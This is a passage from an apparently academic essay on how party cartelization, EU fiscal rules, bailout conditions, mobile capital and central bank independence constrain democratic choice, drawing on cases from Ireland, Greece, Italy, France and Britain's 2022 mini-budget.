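Some of the evidence is encouraging. According to Andeweg, Mair found late in his career that parties in most European countries were gathering into two opposing blocs, which makes it easier for voters to throw a government out. The only exceptions were Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Finland and Switzerland. This finding is hard to reconcile with the 1995 claim that no major party is ever definitively out of power. Mair was not reassured, because he thought the blocs offered less and less choice of policy. By then he also thought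 the cartel article had been "far too sanguine" in treating parties as adapting when they were failing.

Kitschelt, in *Diversification and Reconfiguration of Party Systems in Postindustrial Democracies*, argues more optimistically that parties have become more responsive to citizens in recent decades. He cites the decline of clientelism, in which politicians trade jobs and favours for votes. Parties that can no longer win votes this way might win them with policies, but they might also do so with a likeable leader.

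### The challengers

Martin and Krouwel (2026), in *From cartel to crusade*, still describe cartelization as one of the most common axioms in the comparative study of parties, although the success of new parties since 2010 may make the idea look obsolete. Katz and Mair had expected challengers from the start. In 1995 they wrote that trying to exclude outsiders would give them a grievance, and that parties such as the National Front in France and the Freedom Party in Austria were already gaining from attacks on the other parties' "cosy" arrangements. They expected some newcomers to join the establishment they had denounced. Katz said in 2018, in ECPR's *What cartelisation means for parties, and party systems*, that the cartel party was never meant as an end state that every country would reach.

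Italy's Five Star Movement won a quarter of the vote in 2013 while campaigning against public money for parties, and turned down about €42 million to which it was entitled. Parliament then phased out the direct subsidies and let taxpayers assign 0.2% of their income tax to a party instead. In 2021, after the movement had spent three years in government, its members voted to start taking that money.

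But if the cartel thesis is supported both when challengers are excluded and when they succeed, it is as hard to refute as Crouch's. One test is whether challengers do best where cartels are strongest, as they should if cartels produce them. Austria fits this prediction, since the Freedom Party came first there in 2024 with 29% of the vote. But Britain was supposed to have the weakest cartel, and the combined vote share of Labour and the Conservatives still fell from 82% in 2017 to 57% in 2024. Challengers can evidently succeed without a cartel to rebel against, so their success is weak evidence that one existed.

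*After the Cartel Party* (Piquer and Jäger, 2020) describes the 2010s as a move from cartel parties to "techno-populist" ones, which claim to speak for the whole people and to have the expertise to solve its problems. The Dutch Party for Freedom does not fit easily into any of the four stages. Geert Wilders is its only individual member, so it receives no party subsidy, which Dutch law reserves for parties with at least 1,000 members. It relied on donations and the allowance that parliament pays to every parliamentary group, and in 2023 it won more seats than any other party.

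## Outside commitments bind elected governments

Katz and Mair added the limits that all governing parties share to the later version of the cartel thesis, and these limits became the main subject of Mair's last papers. In *Representative versus responsible government*, Mair (2009) argued that a government should be responsive to public opinion but also responsible, by which he meant that it should honour inherited commitments, legal duties and outside obligations even when voters want something else. The British political scientist A. H. Birch had paired the two ideas in 1964, and thought that disciplined parties could keep them in balance. Mair replaced Birch's "and" with "versus", and in *Fifty years of representative and responsible government*, Flinders (2017) treats this change as a turning point in the debate.

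Mair thought the two demands had become harder to reconcile because commitments constrained governments more, while public opinion was harder to judge now that voters no longer formed large blocs with known interests. He thought parties had also lost the means to explain the conflict to voters. In 1975 Britain's Labour government persuaded union leaders to accept a limit of £6 a week on pay rises, and the leaders persuaded most of their members. The arrangement broke down within four years, so close ties to voters did not make unpopular policy easy even then. But a party without such ties has to make its case in television interviews to people who feel no loyalty to it.

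Mair expected a division of labour in which established parties would govern responsibly and populist challengers would say what voters wanted to hear. *Responsive vs Responsible* (Karremans and Lefkofridi, 2020) reports the objection that populist parties have sometimes governed too, as in Austria.

### Three sources of constraint

Treaties bind governments because courts enforce them and changing them requires other countries' consent. EU law overrides national law, so when ministers agree to a measure in Brussels, their successors cannot repeal it alone, even if they promised voters they would. They have to win over enough other governments or leave the EU, as Britain did in 2020.

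Existing spending commitments and debt constrain governments even when no outside body imposes limits. A new finance minister inherits pensioners, nurses and bondholders who all expect to be paid. Parliament can cut pensions by law, but voters usually want it to keep paying them, so the responsible policy on pensions is often also the responsive one. Interest payments differ because much of the money may go to people who cannot vote in the country.

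Lenders' conditions are the most specific of the three. A treaty might limit the deficit and leave ministers to choose how to meet the limit, while a lender can name the tax, wage or pension it wants changed and withhold the next instalment until parliament acts. These conditions end with the loan programme, whereas treaties can last for generations.

### Ireland, 2010 and 2011

In *Bini Smaghi vs. the Parties* (2011), Mair used Ireland as his main example. According to Andeweg, Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, who sat on the executive board of the European Central Bank (ECB), forced Irish parties to put financial obligations above electoral considerations.

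Ireland made the first decision itself, in September 2008, when its government guaranteed €375 billion of Irish banks' liabilities, about twice the country's yearly output. The banks turned out to be insolvent, and the state took on much of the cost. Public debt rose from 24% of GDP in 2007 to 87% in 2010, according to the European Commission's *Ex post Evaluation of the Economic Adjustment Programme Ireland, 2010-2013* (2015).

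By November 2010 Ireland's banks depended on €140 billion of central bank support. On 19 November the ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, wrote to the Irish finance minister and threatened to cut off emergency funding unless the government committed in writing to seek a bailout, as BBC News reported in *ECB publishes secret Irish bailout letters*. The government applied two days later. When the ECB (2014) published the letter, it maintained that the scale of the domestic crisis, not the letter, had made the application necessary. Ireland probably did need outside money by then, but Trichet's threat left ministers little say over when to ask for it.

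Officials settled the terms within a week. The package came to €85 billion, including €17.5 billion of Ireland's own money. In return, Ireland had to cut the minimum wage by €1 an hour, set binding spending ceilings several years ahead, and use any unexpected revenue to reduce debt, according to a summary from the campaign group Social Justice Ireland (2010). The motion in Dáil Éireann's *Supplementary Order Paper* (2010) stated that payment would follow a "positive evaluation" of Ireland's progress.

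The Dáil, the lower house of parliament, approved the deal on 15 December by 81 votes to 75. The two main opposition parties, Fine Gael and Labour, said they would ask voters for a mandate to renegotiate it, as The Irish Times reported in *Government comfortably wins vote on bailout*.

Irish voters removed their government on 25 February 2011. Fianna Fáil, which had led it, fell from 42% of the vote to 17% and lost 58 of its 78 seats. Fine Gael and Labour won 113 of the 166 seats and formed a coalition. But the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, made clear that the new government had to keep to the bailout terms its predecessor had accepted. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Crisis and Change in Ireland*, written soon after the election, concluded that the new government was not free to act as it chose.

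The government kept some freedom to act. In April it announced that it had added measures of its own to the programme "while respecting the overall fiscal parameters", according to Social Justice Ireland's *Full text of Government's statement on EU/IMF Bailout review* (2011). It reversed the minimum wage cut, as Fine Gael had promised, and halved employers' social insurance payments on low wages. The finance minister, Michael Noonan, called this the "quid pro quo", as WageIndicator reported in *Ireland* (2011). The government also obtained lower interest on its European loans, which saved about €9 billion according to The Irish Times' *Report card*. However, euro-area leaders gave Portugal the same relief in July 2011, so the Irish election may have had little to do with it.

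The deficit targets did not change. The European Commission's evaluation notes that even the easier loan terms did not lead to a discussion about adjusting the targets. Most voters also thought that the banks' bondholders should share the losses, but the lenders exempted unsecured senior bondholders. The change of government therefore altered who bore some of the costs, but not the overall size of the adjustment.

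Two facts complicate the view that the government was acting under orders. The lenders built their programme on the outgoing government's own four-year recovery plan, though ministers finished that plan after talks with the lenders had begun. In a poll just before the Dáil vote, reported by BreakingNews.ie, 51% of respondents backed the bailout and 56% said that Ireland had surrendered sovereignty by accepting it. Since these figures total 107%, at least 7% of respondents must have held both views.

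### Greece, 2015

Greece is a harder test because the challengers were in office. Syriza, a radical left party, won the election of 25 January 2015 with 36% of the vote. Its leader, Alexis Tsipras, had promised to end austerity while keeping the euro.

Greece's bailout was due to run out on 30 June. Five months of talks about extending it failed, and Tsipras called a referendum on the creditors' latest terms, which included higher sales taxes and pension cuts. On 28 June the ECB declined to raise its limit on emergency lending to Greek banks. The government closed the banks the next day and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. On 5 July, 61% of voters rejected the terms, on a turnout of 62.5%.

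Within a week, Tsipras had sent the creditors proposals close to those that voters had just rejected, and 251 of the 300 members of parliament authorized him to negotiate. After all-night talks, euro-area leaders agreed on 13 July to open negotiations on a new programme of up to €86 billion. Greece had to raise sales taxes, cut pension spending and move state assets into a fund intended to raise €50 billion. It also had to agree draft laws in the relevant areas with the creditors before putting them to parliament. On 15 July parliament passed the first measures by 229 votes to 64. Of Syriza's 149 members, 32 voted against, so the government needed opposition votes to carry out a policy it had campaigned against.

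The new programme was even harsher than the one voters rejected, as Andeweg says, in the control it gave creditors over legislation, but its early budget targets were looser. The June terms required a surplus, before interest, of 1% of GDP in 2015 and 2% in 2016. The August agreement allowed a deficit of 0.25% in 2015 and required a surplus of 0.5% in 2016. The creditors had little choice but to loosen the targets because the economy had deteriorated, and a smaller surplus did not necessarily mean smaller cuts.

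Polls found that about three quarters of Greeks wanted to keep the euro, but Tsipras could no longer both keep it and refuse the terms. His critics are right that he went against the referendum result, but leaving the euro would also have gone against a majority. In August he resigned and called an early election, which he won on 20 September with 35.5%. The Syriza members who had broken away over the deal fell just short of the 3% needed to enter parliament. Turnout fell from 64% in January to 57%, so some people who had voted No in July may have seen no point in voting again.

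The creditors were partly responsible for the conflict between the two majorities, since they could have offered better terms. But the outside constraint that Greeks experienced came partly from other governments responding to their own voters. The German parliament had to approve the talks, and did so on 17 July by 439 votes to 119.

### Technocratic cabinets in Italy

Italy twice turned to a prime minister from outside the parties. In August 2011 Trichet and Mario Draghi, then governor of the Bank of Italy, wrote to the prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, asking for spending cuts and changes to pensions and labour law. Berlusconi resigned in November as Italy's borrowing costs soared, and the economist Mario Monti formed a cabinet with no party politicians. The lower house approved it by 556 votes to 61, and parliament passed a severe pension reform the following month. When Monti stood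 for election in 2013, his alliance won about a tenth of the vote.

Draghi himself became prime minister in February 2021, with the support of nearly every large party. Fifteen of his 23 ministers were politicians. His main economic task was to spend about €190 billion of EU recovery money, which the EU paid in instalments as Italy met hundreds of agreed targets.

Both cabinets were constitutional in the usual sense, since they depended on parliament and fell when parties withdrew their support. But voters had difficulty holding anyone to account, because technocrats who do not plan to stand again have little to fear from an election, and parties that all support the same cabinet can all disclaim its decisions.

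### Commitments that voters choose

A people can reasonably decide to bind itself. Voters who expect every government to overspend before an election may want a rule that prevents this, much as a person might put savings in an account with a penalty for early withdrawal. Ireland held a referendum in May 2012 on a European treaty that required governments to write balanced-budget rules into national law, and 60% voted in favour.

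Irish voters were free to reject the treaty, but doing so would have been expensive. Law & Liberty's *Democracy in Europe, Part n* pointed out that the treaty would take effect once twelve euro countries had ratified it, so an Irish No could not stop it and would only have excluded Ireland from future bailout funds. Consent of this kind counts for more if voters can later withdraw it and bear the consequences, which Greek voters found they could not do.

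Scholars also dispute what counts as responsible. In *Beyond 'responsibility vs. responsiveness'*, Crespy, Moreira Ramalho and Schmidt (2024) object that Mair treats responsible government as good government without saying who decides what is good. European leaders appealed to responsibility to justify austerity during the euro crisis, then again in 2020 to justify jointly borrowing €750 billion and giving a large part of it away as grants. Governments bound by EU rules also help write them, and some have blamed Brussels for policies they wanted anyway.

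Iceland, which Andeweg cites in support of Mair, illustrates the objection better than he allows. After the online bank Icesave collapsed in 2008, Britain and the Netherlands demanded that the Icelandic state repay them for compensating savers. Parliament agreed, the president refused to sign, and voters rejected repayment terms in referendums in 2010 and 2011. In 2013 the court that oversees Iceland's agreement with the EU ruled that the state had not broken its legal duties, and the failed bank's remaining assets eventually covered the claims. The supposedly irresponsible voters had refused an obligation that, in the court's view, did not exist. But Iceland had its own currency and central bank, so nobody could close its banks the way Greece's closed.

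### Whether parties still differ

If Mair was right that constraints keep growing, governments should have become steadily less responsive, whichever party led them. Karremans (2021), in *This Time Wasn't Different*, tested this by analysing how finance ministers in France, Germany and Spain justified their budgets in yearly speeches to parliament between 2007 and 2019. He classified a justification as an appeal to responsiveness if the minister said a measure would give resources to particular groups at home, and as an appeal to responsibility if the minister said it was necessary for stable public finances.

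Appeals to responsibility dominated only from 2010 to 2014. After that, responsiveness increased in all three countries, even though France and Spain still had deficits above the EU limit. During the crisis, centre-right cabinets appealed to responsibility more than others. In his summary for JCMS's *The European Decade of Crises*, Karremans concluded that the austerity of those years was a political choice and that European rules did not structurally prevent governments from being responsive.

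This is good evidence against a steady tightening, but it covers three of the largest euro economies, which have the most influence over the rules and the best chance of bending them. Ministers may also change their language more than their budgets. The study is therefore consistent with Mair being right about Ireland in 2011 but wrong about Europe in general.

### The revised fiscal rules and France

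EU treaties cap government deficits at 3% of GDP and public debt at 60%. In 2011 the EU strengthened these rules, with deadlines for countries that exceeded the limits and fines for euro members that failed to comply. It has been reluctant to impose the fines. When Spain and Portugal missed their targets in 2016, finance ministers set the fines at zero.

The EU revised the rules again in April 2024. A country above either ceiling now agrees a plan that limits how fast its spending can grow. The limit excludes items such as interest payments and any spending that new taxes cover, so ministers can choose between cutting spending and raising taxes. The country has four years to put its debt on a downward path, or seven if it promises suitable reforms and investment. A newly appointed government can submit a new plan.

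The EU placed France under its excessive deficit procedure in July 2024, the same month an early election left the French parliament without a majority. France's deficit that year was 5.8% of GDP, and the EU gave it until 2029 to get below 3%. In December the National Assembly voted out Prime Minister Michel Barnier over his social security budget. His successor, François Bayrou, proposed €44 billion of savings, including the abolition of two public holidays, and lost a confidence vote in September 2025 by 364 to 194.

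In 2023 the government had raised the retirement age from 62 to 64 without a final vote in the Assembly and against the wishes of about two thirds of the public. Bayrou's successor, Sébastien Lecornu, suspended the increase until after the 2027 presidential election to keep the Socialists from voting him out. Bayrou had aimed for a deficit of 4.6% in 2026, but the budget that France adopted in February 2026 aimed for 5%.

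French voters and their representatives thus won a concession that Greek voters could not, mainly because France could still borrow from investors instead of depending on official lenders. The EU rules set a deadline for each prime minister but did not specify the cuts, and France would have had to finance its deficit even without the rules. The deputies who rejected Barnier's and Bayrou's plans did not agree on an alternative. The left wanted higher taxes on the rich and the right wanted lower spending, so no budget could have satisfied them all.

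## Mobile capital narrows what voters can choose

France avoided official lenders because private investors kept buying its bonds. Private investors can charge governments more for loans or put their money elsewhere, though they don't write conditions as official lenders do. The structural power of capital is the influence investors have over policy, even without lobbying, because they can withhold or move investment.

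The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known account of this constraint in "The Market as Prison" (1982). Governments in a market economy cannot order firms to build factories or hire people, so they must offer them incentives. If a new law makes investment less profitable, firms invest less and unemployment rises. Nobody has to intend this as a punishment, but it hurts ministers at the next election, so they avoid such laws. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight. Some voters might like the idea, but no party would do it if it caused mass unemployment and capital flight. Lindblom did not propose abolishing the market, since no democratic state had ever arisen without one.

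How investors react to a policy depends partly on rules that governments make. A country that restricts the movement of money, or agrees tax rates with its neighbours, gives investors less reason to leave. This counts against the objection that every policy has consequences and that a government avoiding bad ones is still free. Politicians also act on forecasts, which may be wrong. Opponents of Britain's minimum wage predicted heavy job losses before it began in 1999. By 2024 it had reached two thirds of median hourly pay, and the official Low Pay Commission had found little sign of serious harm to employment.

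### A tax on capital that can leave

Suppose a country's firms would report £100 billion of taxable profits at a tax rate close to zero, and that these profits shrink as the rate rises because firms move. A simple formula for taxable profits is K0·exp(−εt), where K0 is the £100 billion, t is the tax rate and ε measures how readily capital leaves. If ε is 2, each extra percentage point of tax drives away about 2% of the remaining profits.

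Revenue is the tax rate times the base, t·K0·exp(−εt). Its slope, K0·exp(−εt)·(1 − εt), is zero when t = 1/ε. Below that rate, a tax rise increases revenue. Above it, a tax rise reduces revenue because the loss of taxable profits outweighs the higher rate.

| Tax rate | Revenue if ε = 2 | Revenue if ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £8.2 billion | £6.7 billion |
| 25% | £15.2 billion | £9.2 billion |
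| 50% | £18.4 billion | £6.8 billion |
| 75% | £16.7 billion | £3.7 billion |

When ε rises from 2 to 4, the revenue-maximizing rate falls from 50% to 25%, and the most the government can collect is halved. Voters who want more money for hospitals can still elect a party that promises a 50% rate, but that rate would now raise less than a 25% rate.

### Rodrik's trilemma

In *How Far Will International Economic Integration Go?* (2000), the economist Dani Rodrik described a broader conflict between open markets and democracy. He argued that the world can have at most two of three things: deep economic integration, in which borders hardly affect trade or investment; the sovereign nation-state; and mass politics, in which everyone can vote and governments respond to organized groups.

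The gold standard before 1914 combined economic integration with national sovereignty. Governments fixed their currencies to gold and let capital move freely, so they sometimes had to raise interest rates even if people lost their jobs. Doing so became politically impossible between the wars, once workers had the vote and strong unions. The journalist Thomas Friedman called the modern version of these constraints the "Golden Straitjacket", in which a country grows richer but its parties differ about as much as Pepsi and Coke.

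The postwar Bretton Woods system combined sovereignty with mass politics. Countries gradually lowered trade barriers but kept controls on capital, which let western European governments build welfare states. The United States combines integration with mass politics. It has a single national market, and its fiercest political battles are over the federal government, but the individual states have given up much of their power. Rodrik thought the world might eventually do the same, though probably not for a century.

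In the 1990s, Argentina accepted tight limits on its economic policy to attract foreign capital. Rodrik (2002) recounts in *Feasible Globalizations* that in 2001 its leaders broke their commitments to pensioners, public employees and bank depositors to pay foreign creditors in full. Investors still left because they doubted that the public would accept this. Riots that December forced out the economy minister and the president. Argentines regained some control over policy, but their economy shrank by about 11% the following year.

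The trilemma is strictly true only of complete integration, which is still far off. Rodrik cites a calculation that Canadian provinces traded 20 times as much with one another as with equally distant American states. A country can also open its markets to foreign cars and still restrict short-term lending from abroad. The trilemma therefore helps explain why integration puts pressure on democratic politics, but it cannot be used to predict how much control voters would lose under a particular agreement.

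### Citizens and creditors

In *The Rise of the European Consolidation State*, Streeck (2015) argues that a government in debt has two constituencies, its citizens (the *Staatsvolk*) and the investors who lend to it (the *Marktvolk*). Citizens vote every few years, while investors judge the government continually through bond auctions. In what he calls a consolidation state, the government promises to put its debts to investors before everything it owes its citizens. Greece's lenders openly imposed this priority, but a government can also adopt it voluntarily to keep its borrowing costs low.

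Higher interest rates can cost a state a lot. If its debt equals a year's national output and it spends 40% of output annually, a two-point rise in the average interest rate on that debt costs 2% of output a year, or a twentieth of public spending. The cost grows gradually because the state pays the new rate only as it replaces old loans.

Streeck blames the growth of public debt since the 1970s mainly on the difficulty of taxing companies and the rich, who can move their money abroad. Governments borrowed instead, so wealthy people could earn interest by lending the state money that it might otherwise have taxed.

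Streeck's two peoples overlap more than their names suggest, since pension funds buy government bonds on behalf of ordinary workers. Creditors' power also does not grow in simple proportion to a state's debt. Streeck notes that Japan was borrowing at record-low rates despite its huge debt.

### The British mini-budget

On 23 September 2022 the British chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced £45 billion of tax cuts funded by borrowing. He abolished the top rate of income tax and cancelled a rise in corporation tax from 19% to 25%. He did not publish the usual independent forecast. The pound fell by about 4% against the dollar that day, according to Professional Pensions' *Bank of England says lessons must be learned from LDI crisis*.

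Investors also sold British government bonds, known as gilts. A bond's yield is the return it gives a buyer at its current price, so yields rise as prices fall. The figures below are approximate yields on gilts due for repayment in thirty years.

| Date in 2022 | Event | Thirty-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Day before the mini-budget | 3.8% |
| 23 September | Kwarteng announces the tax cuts | 4.1% |
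| 27 September | Pension investment funds rush to raise cash | 5.0% by evening |
| 28 September | The Bank of England starts buying gilts | 4.0% by evening |
| 12 October | Two days before the Bank is due to stop | Above 5% during the day |
| 17 October | A new chancellor cancels most of the tax cuts | 4.4% |

Much of this selling came from funds that ran "liability-driven investment", or LDI, for pension schemes. These funds borrowed money to hold more gilts than the schemes could otherwise afford. Suppose a fund has £100 million of its own and borrows £200 million to hold £300 million of gilts. If yields rise by one percentage point, long-dated gilts might lose a fifth of their value. The fund then holds £240 million of gilts and still owes £200 million, so only £40 million is its own. To get back to three pounds of gilts for every pound of its own, it has to sell half its remaining gilts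 or ask the pension schemes for cash. When many funds sell at once, yields rise further, which forces more sales.

Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank, told MPs in a letter that there had been a risk of at least £50 billion in extra gilt sales within a short time, in a market that had been trading about £12 billion a day. The Bank offered to buy up to £65 billion of gilts. It had spent only about £3.5 billion a week later, when City A.M. published *Mini budget market turmoil partly triggered BoE emergency intervention, dep governor says*. By the end, it had spent about £19 billion.

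The prime minister, Liz Truss, dismissed Kwarteng on 14 October and restored the corporation tax rise. His successor, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled most of the other cuts three days later, and Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

Voters had never endorsed the mini-budget, so markets did not overrule them. Truss had become prime minister with the votes of 81,326 Conservative Party members, fewer than one in 500 registered voters. The party's 2019 manifesto had promised not to borrow for day-to-day spending, and most people told pollsters that the mini-budget was unfair. Investors therefore increased the congruence between policy and public opinion without giving the public any more control. A popular plan that needed as much borrowing and came with as little explanation could have met the same reaction.

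Voters still had some influence. The Conservative MPs who abandoned Truss knew that some polls put Labour more than 30 points ahead, and nobody can say how many would have kept supporting her if bond investors alone had objected.

The pension funds' borrowing also makes the crisis a poor measure of what investors thought of the plan. Researchers at the Bank later estimated that forced sales caused at least half of the fall in gilt prices. In September 2025 thirty-year yields reached 5.7%, higher than at any point in 2022, but they had risen more slowly and the Bank did not need to step in. Regulators could have reduced the danger beforehand, but Cunliffe confirmed that the Bank had not run stress tests on LDI funds, according to Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told*. Regulators have since made the funds hold much larger reserves, so a future government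 should have more time to explain or correct an unpopular budget.

### What investors punish

Lindblom's argument seems to imply that a government cannot take much from the owners of capital without losing investment. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, tested this with a formal model and found that the answer depends on the kind of tax. With the right taxes and transfers, investment can continue under almost any division of consumption between workers and owners.

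Taxing only the profits that owners take out of a firm does not discourage investment. Suppose an owner has £100 of profit and could earn 10% a year by reinvesting it. Without a tax, reinvesting means giving up £100 of spending today to gain £10 a year. With a 40% tax on whatever the owner takes out, it means giving up £60 of spending today to gain £6 a year after tax. The return is 10% in both cases.

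The tax discourages investment when owners expect it but it has not yet begun. If the 40% rate starts next year, the owner can take out £100 tax-free now, or reinvest it and have £110 next year, which leaves £66 after tax. Most people would take the money now. A party that looks likely to win on a promise to tax profits can therefore cause investment to fall before it takes office, even if the tax would do no lasting damage.

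Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995), in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, similarly found that capital's ability to move abroad tightens the limits on governments only when investors expect taxes to rise. Investors may have good reason to expect this. *Vanishing Tax on Capital Income in the Open Economy* points out that taxing the return on existing capital is efficient, because the investment has already happened, whereas taxing new investment slows growth. A government that promises not to tax new factories may therefore be tempted to tax them once they are built, and the promise is hard to believe because voters can change their minds.

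Bond investors seem to ignore much of what governments do. The political scientist Layna Mosley interviewed fund managers and analysed bond yields for *Global Capital and National Governments* (2003). She found that in rich countries, investors mostly watched inflation and the size of the deficit, and paid little attention to how governments divided their spending. They examined poorer countries much more closely, because default seemed more likely there. In *Moving markets?* (2020), Mosley, Victoria Paniagua and Erik Wibbels likewise predicted that changes to labour law or corporate taxes would have few systematic effects on government borrowing costs.

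The mini-budget is consistent with Mosley's finding. It proposed lower taxes for companies and high earners, but investors still sold gilts because it also meant more borrowing when inflation was high. A government that pays for generous pensions with unpopular taxes may have more to fear from voters than from bond investors.

Investors' worries can change, however. In *Signaling Virtue or Vulnerability?*, a study of 23 rich countries from 1980 to 2017, Barta, Baccaro and Johnston argue that sharing a currency reassures investors who fear inflation but becomes a liability when they fear default, because it leaves a government with fewer ways to respond to a shock. The United States has more freedom than most countries. Mosley writes in *Exorbitant Politics?* that the dollar's global role has let the country borrow cheaply and put off painful choices about taxes and spending.

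### Lower company taxes, larger welfare states

The average corporate tax rate in the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 24% in 2025, counting regional taxes. Rates in 2025 ranged from 9% in Hungary to 35% in Colombia, with Germany at about 30% and the United States at about 26%. But Britain raised its main rate to 25% in 2023, the increase that Kwarteng had tried to cancel.

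This looks like the tax example in practice, but tax revenue has not fallen as a share of national output. In the average OECD country, corporate tax revenue rose from about 2% of output in 1965 to about 4% in 2022, as firms became more profitable, more businesses became companies, and governments closed some exemptions. Taxes of all kinds reached a record 34% of output in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Streeck's claim that rich democracies have become less able to tax. Public social spending, at about a fifth of output, is also higher than in 2000.

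Earlier evidence also suggests that the threat of disinvestment has a limited effect. In *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, Swank found that governments in 16 rich democracies tended to cut corporate taxes when business investment was low, especially in a crisis, but the effect was small.

Capital mobility may affect who pays for the state more than how much it can spend. Denmark taxes company profits at 22% and funds its large welfare state mainly through income tax and a 25% sales tax, which are harder for workers and shoppers to avoid. Danish voters can have generous services while capital moves freely, but would find it harder to make shareholders pay for them. Welfare spending may even help countries stay open to capital. Comelli and Perfeito Da Silva argue in *Who the welfare state protects shapes a country's financial openness* that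 countries which protect workers can allow capital to move freely, while those that spend mainly on pensioners still restrict it.

### The global minimum tax

Governments can also make capital less mobile by agreeing on a minimum tax, which lowers ε in the formula. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed that multinational groups with yearly revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they operate. Suppose a French group earns a €100 million profit in a territory that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside some allowances for staff and buildings, the group owes another €10 million. The territory can collect this first, then France if the territory doesn't, then other countries where the group operates if France doesn't. The group therefore gains much less by moving its profits, and the territory gains nothing by leaving the €10 million for another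 country to collect.

EU countries and Britain began applying the rules in 2024, but the United States never adopted them. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force there, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied it to American firms. In June the other rich democracies of the G7 agreed to exempt multinationals with American parent companies from the rules that let one country tax low-taxed profits in another. Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. Nearly 150 countries and territories accepted the exemption in January 2026, for financial years starting that month or later.

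American groups still owe the 15% minimum tax in countries that collect it themselves, such as Ireland. Their other foreign profits fall under an American minimum tax of roughly 12.6% to 14%. That tax applies to foreign profits as a whole, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another. If an American group books profits in a territory that does not collect the top-up to 15%, France can no longer use the global rules to collect it instead, even if French voters want it to.

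## Decisions pass to central banks and regulators

Bond investors watch inflation because it erodes the value of what a government repays them. A government can reassure them by handing control of money to people whom ministers cannot direct. The Continental Congress tried this during the Revolutionary War, after printing so much money that its currency was almost worthless. To limit its own power, it founded the Bank of North America, whose directors answered only to private shareholders. Chief Justice John Roberts recounts this history in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a Supreme Court case about a president's attempt to dismiss a central banker.

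### Why politicians give power away

Governments are often tempted to break a promise once people have relied on it, as with the promise not to tax new factories. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government says it will not build flood defences for anyone who settles on a flood plain. People expect it to give in once houses are standing, so they build, and the government ends up paying for defences it never wanted. It would do better if it could make a promise it was unable to break.

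Politicians also delegate because they lack expertise and time. American law bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and Congress leaves the Federal Trade Commission to work out what that means in particular trades. The commission also decides how websites must get parents' consent before they collect children's data. But the need for expertise does not explain why politicians make some experts hard to dismiss, since ministers also employ engineers and epidemiologists whose advice they are free to reject.

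Politicians also delegate decisions for a less creditable reason, to avoid blame. In the early 1980s the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raised interest rates to about 20% to bring down inflation. Builders who could not sell houses sent planks to its chairman, Paul Volcker, and members of Congress could join in the complaints. In Katz's view, elected politicians shed responsibility as parties stop competing over inflation and unemployment, two of voters' main concerns. But delegation does not always protect politicians. Jimmy Carter appointed Volcker in 1979 and lost the presidency the following year.

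### The inflation-bias argument

Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to inflation, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (1983). In a common textbook version, a government chooses inflation, π, to minimize this loss:

loss = ½π² + ½λ(y − yn − k)²

Output, y, depends on how far inflation exceeds the rate that people expected, πe:

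y = yn + b(π − πe)

Here yn is the natural level of output, where the economy settles when people predict inflation correctly. The government wants output to be k higher than that, perhaps because taxes and monopolies keep employment too low. The weight λ measures how much the government cares about output compared with inflation, and b measures how strongly output responds to unexpected inflation. Workers have already agreed their wages, so if prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people and produce more.

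The government takes expectations as given when it chooses π. Substituting the second equation into the first and setting the derivative to zero gives:

π + λb[b(π − πe) − k] = 0

If people predict inflation correctly, πe equals π and the surprise disappears, which leaves π = λbk. Output is then at its natural level, so the government gains nothing from the inflation.

Suppose λ and b are both 1 and k is 4. The government's best choice is then halfway between expected inflation and 4%. If people expect no inflation, it chooses 2%. People who foresee this expect 2%, so it chooses 3%, and so on until expected and actual inflation both reach 4%. At that point, the harm from slightly more inflation equals the benefit of surprising people with it.

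| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above natural level | Loss, with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government keeps a promise of zero inflation | 0% | 0% | 0 | 8 |
| People believe the promise and the government breaks it | 0% | 2% | 2 | 4 |
| People know that the government would break it | 4% | 4% | 0 | 16 |
| A central banker with λ = 0.25 decides | 1% | 1% | 0 | 8.5 |

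The last row shows the solution Kenneth Rogoff proposed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). The government appoints someone who cares less about output than the government does, and does not interfere with that person's decisions. Inflation falls from 4% to 1%, and average output stays the same.

The banker lets output fall further than the government would when a shock hits the economy. Suppose an oil shortage would cut output by 2% if inflation stayed at its expected rate. A government with λ of 1 lets inflation rise from 4% to 5%, which limits the loss of output to 1%. The banker lets inflation rise only from 1% to 1.4%, and output falls by 1.6%. Rogoff therefore recommended a banker who dislikes inflation more than society does but still cares about output. How strongly the banker should dislike inflation is a political question, since people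 who might lose their jobs and people living on fixed pensions would probably choose different values of λ.

The argument depends on k being greater than zero, because a government content with the natural level of output has no reason to create surprise inflation. Alan Blinder, vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, wrote that he never encountered the temptation to do so there. The model also assumes that people understand the government's aims and that only surprises raise output. In a second 1983 paper, Barro and Gordon showed that a government that expects to deal with the same public for years might keep inflation fairly low on its own to protect its reputation.

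In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995), Bennett McCallum objected that a government tempted to break a promise about inflation will also be tempted to break its promise to leave the central bank alone. Delegation solves the problem only if taking the power back is slow or difficult, so the obstacles that make the promise credible also make it harder for voters to reverse the decision.

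### Did independence lower inflation?

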